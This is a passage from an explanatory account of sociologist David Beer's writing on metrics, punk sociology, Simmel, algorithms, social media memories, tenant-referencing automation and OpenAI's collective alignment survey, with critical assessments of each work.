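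He also partly accepted Williams's criticism, naming resistance as one of the questions that *Metric Power* leaves open and suggesting that researchers look for it beyond the workplace. He had meant both *Metric Power* and *The Data Gaze* to raise questions more than to settle them. That is a reasonable aim for books that introduce concepts, but it is hard to reconcile with their confident statements about how powerful metrics and analytics are. Judging a metric's power requires studying how often people ignore, game or refuse it.

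### Punk, Simmel and a fence that wasn't there

Beer's other books from these years are partly reactions to the ones before. He told Smith that he thinks of books as albums, and that he admired the Welsh band Super Furry Animals for trying to make every album different.

In *Punk Sociology*, an 89-page book published in January 2014, Beer argues that sociologists should learn from punk's do-it-yourself spirit by writing directly, taking risks, borrowing ideas from outside the university and worrying less about hierarchy. He contrasts this with a self-important "prog" sociology, named after the progressive rock that punks despised. Several chapters are short and stripped back, like punk songs. He doubts that anyone will reverse the spread of market thinking in universities, and thinks sociology can best protect itself by being lively enough to attract people. But he does not want everyone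 to speed up, and suggests that slow work such as translation or long-term studies could be a small rebellion against the way universities measure academics.

Dave O'Brien, then a lecturer in cultural industries at City University London, found the book "readable, fun, intriguing and vital" but thought that Beer, who had relied on punks' own stories about themselves, romanticised punk. O'Brien pointed out that punk was also commercial, and that Malcolm McLaren, the manager of the Sex Pistols, was interested in money and individual success. Punk's self-reliance and suspicion of hierarchy also fitted Margaret Thatcher's politics quite well. The objection matters beyond the history, because if punk values suit an entrepreneurial university, they may be a poor defence against one. O'Brien also doubted that an expensive academic hardback would reach many people outside universities.

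Carrigan, in *Review of punk sociology*, also had doubts about Beer's history of punk. Beer had called the original movement short-lived, but Carrigan had been going to punk gigs for more than a decade. He thought this hardly mattered, because Beer was using punk as a source of ideas rather than writing its history. He liked the parts on blogs, podcasts and other ways of reaching the public best, and found less in the book about how researchers could work together over a long period.

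After *The Data Gaze*, Beer felt he had nothing more to say about data for the moment. He turned to Georg Simmel, the German sociologist who wrote about money, fashion and city life around 1900. Beer had wanted to write about Simmel for years, but his first plan was too large, so he limited *Georg Simmel's Concluding Thoughts* (2019) to the late writings. He drew from them the idea that people build their picture of the world out of fragments. Two people can therefore form quite different pictures from what they come across, and Beer thought this helped to explain politics in a crowded media environment. He also took from Simmel an interest in how people change boundaries by pushing against them. Beer advised working with old theorists and updating their ideas, without expecting them to have the answers.

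While writing that book, Beer was also working on *The Quirks of Digital Culture* (2019), which he compared to a quick pop record after a long-winded one. Its method also comes from Simmel, whose approach the sociologist David Frisby had described as "sociological impressionism". For Beer, this meant starting from small things and looking for the larger changes behind them. His examples include the end of the printed business directory the Yellow Pages and of the music paper *New Musical Express*.

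The best example is a television advert that addressed Beer by name and tried to sell him fence paint, though he didn't have a fence. He argued that personalised media usually attract little attention, but a mistake like this makes people notice what a company does and doesn't know about them. He compared the awkwardness to a conversation in which nobody has agreed on the rules. Some viewers enjoy being recognised and others find it creepy, and the book's last chapter is about that mixture of comfort and discomfort.

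Oddities can suggest good questions, but drawing conclusions from them is risky because an advert that gets things wrong is memorable, while hundreds that guess correctly, or that nobody watches, go unmentioned. The fence paint example shows that personalisation can fail in a revealing way, but not how often it fails or whether it sells paint.

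## What has he argued about algorithms and AI?

Eight years after his first article on the power of algorithms, Beer (2017) argued in *The Social Power of Algorithms* that researchers should study both what algorithms do and what effect the idea of "the algorithm" has when people use it to explain or justify a decision. The article introduced a journal issue of the same name that he edited.

### The code and the word

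Beer begins with the code, which determines which pages a search engine lists first and which friends' posts a person sees in a news feed. Organisations also build algorithms into their decisions about how to treat people. Beer asks how much discretion staff keep once software has made a recommendation, and whether constant sorting narrows people's lives by offering them more of what they already like. He leaves most of the detail to his contributors. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, for example, writes about the "hypernudge", in which software steers people by using data about them to continually rearrange their options.

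Beer analyses the idea of the algorithm using Foucault's argument that power depends on what a society accepts as true. An algorithm's output can become an accepted truth; for instance, a lender's staff may treat an applicant as risky once software has rated them so. Talk about algorithms can have a similar effect. If a manager says an algorithm made a choice, the choice sounds neutral and efficient, and is harder to argue with. Beer thought such talk also helped algorithms spread into new organisations, much as he thought the marketing of analytics companies did.

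He called this second argument tentative, and it needs more evidence. He wrote that people largely trust algorithms for their precision and objectivity, but cited no research on trust. In August 2020, after an algorithm lowered many English pupils' A-level grades and the government abandoned the results, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Johnson used the word for a political purpose, as Beer's argument would suggest, but he used it to shift blame rather than to claim authority.

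Beer also warned that anyone who detaches code from its social setting is likely to misunderstand it. His opening example illustrates this, although he used it mainly to show that people imagine algorithms as almost irresistible predictors. In the television drama *Casual*, Alex runs a dating site called Snooger and can't stop improving its matching algorithm. By the second season, the company is in trouble because the algorithm works so well that members find lasting partners and leave. The remedy is to make its predictions worse. A programmer who compared the two versions of the code would probably take the change for a mistake unless they knew how a dating site earns its money.

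Google's PageRank, for example, estimates a page's authority largely from the links to it from other pages, so the results depend on the habits of everyone who writes web pages. Some of those people alter their pages to rank higher, and Google alters its code in response.

Beer admitted that his own title created "something of a problem" because it implies that algorithms hold power themselves. Two of his contributors, Daniel Neyland and Norma Möllers, argue that power results from the arrangements around an algorithm. Their account improves on the 2009 article, which left it unclear who was responsible for what the software did. Beer also thought that few scholars could master both social theory and the details of coding, so the research would probably need teams.

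### Old posts as memories

Beer's next book on the subject, *Social Media and the Automatic Production of Memory* (2021), is about algorithms that remind people of things they posted years ago. In a review with the same title, Chan (2022) gives Timehop, Facebook Memories and Instagram Throwbacks as examples. Beer wrote the book with Benjamin Jacobsen, his former doctoral student. According to the publisher's description, they used their own qualitative research along with documents and reports from the industry.

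Their subtitle includes the words "classification" and "ranking", the two operations that turn a store of old posts into "memories". Software first classifies each post, for example as a holiday or a birthday, and then ranks the posts because it can show only a few. If someone has put 3,000 photographs online in ten years, the software is more likely to show them a birthday picture with 80 likes than an unlabelled picture of a kitchen, even if the kitchen picture is the last one anyone took of a grandparent's house.

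According to another review, *Social Media and the Automatic Production of Memory*, the book opens with the critic Walter Benjamin, who compared a person remembering to an archaeologist. On social media, software does much of the digging. In *As social media classify and rank our memories* (LSE Impact Blog, 2021), Beer and Jacobsen ask where the meaning and authenticity of memories will come from when they are "dug up and marked out on our behalf". They add that even seemingly benign algorithms shape people's daily lives.

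This had already gone badly at Facebook in December 2014, when its Year in Review feature showed the American web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year, surrounded by drawings of people at a party. The software counted reactions to a photograph without being able to distinguish congratulations from condolences.

It is harder to establish that these features change how people remember. Families have long relied on albums that one person put together, and a parent who leaves out the bad holidays is also ranking the past. With these features, a company selects the memories instead, and it gains when people come back to look. Researchers could test whether this changes people's memories by comparing those who use the features with those who have switched them off, preferably over several years.

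### Tensions

Bristol University Press published *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* in November 2022, though the book is dated 2023. Beer uses "algorithmic thinking" to mean ways of knowing and deciding that people hand over to automated systems, or model on them. In the book's introduction, *Tense Thinking and the Myths of an Algorithmic New Life*, Beer (2023) writes that "we are living in algorithmic times", though he worries about sounding too epochal. His cases include the art market, the smart home, financial technology, AI patents and neural networks, according to Progressive Geographies' *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*.

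In *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, Ural (2023) explains that Beer arranges these tensions along two axes. One runs from human involvement to its removal, and the other from the known to the unknown. Beer thinks automation moves back and forth along these axes, as designers remove people from a process and then find reasons to bring them back.

One example is the art market's use of blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A buyer can use it to check who has owned a work without trusting a dealer's word. Beer calls this aim "posthuman security", because the system seems safe when people can't interfere with it. But a blockchain can only show that nobody has changed an entry, not that the entry was true. If someone registers a forged painting as genuine, the record will preserve the mistake, so a buyer still needs an expert to examine the canvas. In his chapter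 on the perceived limits of algorithms, Beer also finds people returning to check the quality of automated decisions.

On the other axis, social media feeds and staff monitoring extend what organisations can know. Machine learning can have the opposite effect, because it may produce a good answer through steps nobody can follow. Beer calls this "nonknowledge", a word he borrows from the French writer Georges Bataille. In his chapter on it in *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2022), he quotes the physicist Leon Cooper, who predicted that people would work with reasoning machines on problems "beyond the capacity of our minds".

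Beer ends the book with "the will to automate", a phrase he adapts from Foucault's "will to know" to describe the drive to hand more and more knowing and deciding to automated systems. The phrase is memorable but leaves open whose will it is. A letting agent may automate to save on wages, an engineer may do it out of curiosity, and a family may buy a smart doorbell because the neighbours have one. In response to *Metric Power*, Thomas Christie Williams had asked who was driving the spread of metrics, and readers could ask the same about automation.

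Haktan Ural, of Ankara University, did not share these doubts. Ural thought the subject badly needed theory and praised Beer for supplying so many new concepts and for avoiding both pessimism and celebration. Ural's only reservation was that the book's audience is hard to identify. A long list of concepts is not always a strength, though, since researchers also need to know when a concept doesn't apply. Jaton's review, *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2025), appeared in French in an anthropology journal.

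### The machine its builder couldn't explain

Beer has continued to write for general readers, including in a newsletter called *The Fragment*. His fullest public statement on AI is *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*, a long 2023 article in The Conversation that draws on the research for the book. It is about neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are good enough, so the programmer doesn't write the resulting rules.

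Beer's account starts in London in 1956, when Jack Cowan, a mathematician in his early twenties, went to see a "learning machine" that Wilfred Taylor had spent several years building by hand. It appeared to learn associations and retrieve data. Cowan asked how it worked, and Taylor could not tell him. Cowan concluded that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on", and in the 1990s still found the published papers hard to follow. Beer then tells a similar story about the psychologists David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, who spent hours adjusting their own networks. Rumelhart recalled that they didn't understand why the models worked or failed.

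Taylor's machine moves along both of Beer's axes, away from human involvement and towards the unknown. It finds the associations itself, so its builder can't explain them. Other researchers wanted to go further. The Finnish scientist Teuvo Kohonen said in 1993 that a "self-organising" system was his dream, and imagined one monitoring every aircraft and nuclear power station.

Beer argued that the developers of neural networks have pursued the unexplainable from the start, a stronger claim than the common one that these networks are hard to explain. They modelled their systems on the brain, which nobody understood, and came to see opacity as a mark of an advanced system. He therefore predicted that the more AI affects people's lives, the less they are likely to understand how or why. He noted that the European Union was preparing an AI law that would demand transparency and human oversight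 for high-risk systems, but he thought the history of neural networks showed a trend away from transparency.

His evidence supports the weaker claim much better. Rumelhart was describing a failure to understand rather than an ambition, and Cowan thought there might be "something fishy" about a machine that nobody could explain. Kohonen wanted a machine that could run itself but also show people at once what condition an aircraft was in. Beer also treats the phrase "hidden layers" as significant, but in engineering it only means the layers between input and output. An engineer can read every number in them, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

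Researchers have made some progress in understanding these systems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models and found that it picked out possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Beer may still be right that understanding will fall behind as the systems grow, but "impossible" in the headline is too strong. Regulators may not need a full explanation, since they can test whether a system treats similar applicants alike without knowing what each unit does.

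### Who gets the flat

Beer's research on housing gave him evidence from people who work with algorithms, which his earlier books lacked. The project ran from January 2022 to December 2023, according to the University of York's *Collaborations and top research areas from the last five years*. Alison Wallace led it, with Beer, Roger Burrows, Alexandra Ciocanel and James Cussens. Cussens works on machine learning, so the team was the kind Beer had recommended in 2017.

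In *The rise of algorithmic tenant referencing in England's private rented sector*, Wallace, Burrows and colleagues studied how landlords, letting agents and the companies that serve them assess people who want to rent a home. They explain that a reference can decide who gets a home, and that algorithms now often help to produce it. They report that regulators were concerned about how much data companies collected. There was also public alarm that landlords might want access to tenants' bank account data.

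Beer's 2017 claim that people largely trust algorithms does not fit this sector very well. In *Automation hesitancy*, Beer, Wallace, Ciocanel and the rest of the team (2023) describe "confidence deficits" in the use of algorithms and limits on how far automation goes. The title is their term for this reluctance. The paper is a useful correction to the will to automate, because it shows that a business can buy the software and still be reluctant to let it make decisions.

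In *Valuing the manual*, Beer, Wallace and Burrows (2024) used extensive interviews to examine what people in housing mean when they call part of a process "manual". Sometimes they mean that a person fills in a form, and sometimes that a person checks or approves a result. The interviewees used the word to distinguish human work from the algorithm's, and they attached value to the human work.

These three kinds of manual work give staff very different amounts of control. Someone who types an applicant's income into a form has no say in the decision. Someone who approves the result might read the whole file or might just click a button without reading it. Interviews alone can't establish how often staff overrule the software, which an applicant would want to know, but records of the decisions could if the companies were willing to share them.

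Beer returned to music at about the same time. White Rose Research Online lists a 2025 article he wrote with Victor Ávila Torres on how trust and people's objectives shape their everyday encounters with streaming algorithms. The article gives listeners a larger role than his 2009 writing on Last.fm, which focused on what the software did to them.

### What AI should do

In June and July 2025, Beer gave public lectures on the future of work and on handling the tensions of AI in organisations. His most recent article on AI, *What ought AI do?* (Beer, 2026), is about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in line with what people want or think right. It examines a survey that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in August 2025 under the name "collective alignment".

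OpenAI asked 1,012 people in 19 countries to rank possible chatbot answers to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then looked for places where the two rankings differed. In one procedure, an AI model proposed changes to the document and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes and an AI model compared them with the participants' written reasons. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the existing document. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

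Beer reads this through Georg Simmel's last book, *The View of Life* (1918), which discusses the "ought", people's sense of what should happen. Simmel argued that people form the ought as they live, in tension with how things actually are, rather than finding it outside life as an existing law. It also differs from one person to another. Beer argues that OpenAI makes the mistake Simmel warned about by treating the right behaviour for AI as something that already exists, which a survey can find and engineers can then put into a model.

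He also takes from Simmel the idea that settling on one "ought" changes how people arrive at the next. For example, if a chatbot always gives both sides of a political question because most survey participants preferred that, its users may after a few years come to expect balance from any good answer. A new survey would then partly measure the chatbot's influence on them. A music chart has the same problem when it reflects the service's own recommendations.

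Beer asks who decides what AI should do, and what gives the decision its authority. He argues that some of the authority comes from the survey itself, because OpenAI can present a change, or a decision to change nothing, as what the public wanted.

He is a little unfair to OpenAI, which wrote that there will probably never be one set of behaviours that suits everyone, and gave this as a reason for letting users personalise its models. Beer quotes the passage but still says the company treats the ought as fixed. Other details he quotes would have made a stronger case. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-ranking rules in its document, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. Participants also had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Beer leaves a full critique of the methods to later research and does not discuss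 the particular findings, so he can't show whether a different survey would have produced different rules.

Simmel also offers little help to a company that has to choose a default before it releases a chatbot. Beer could reply that sociologists don't have to do the company's job. He continues the subject in a chapter on Simmel and machine learning, which the University of York lists as forthcoming in the *Elgar Companion to Georg Simmel*.
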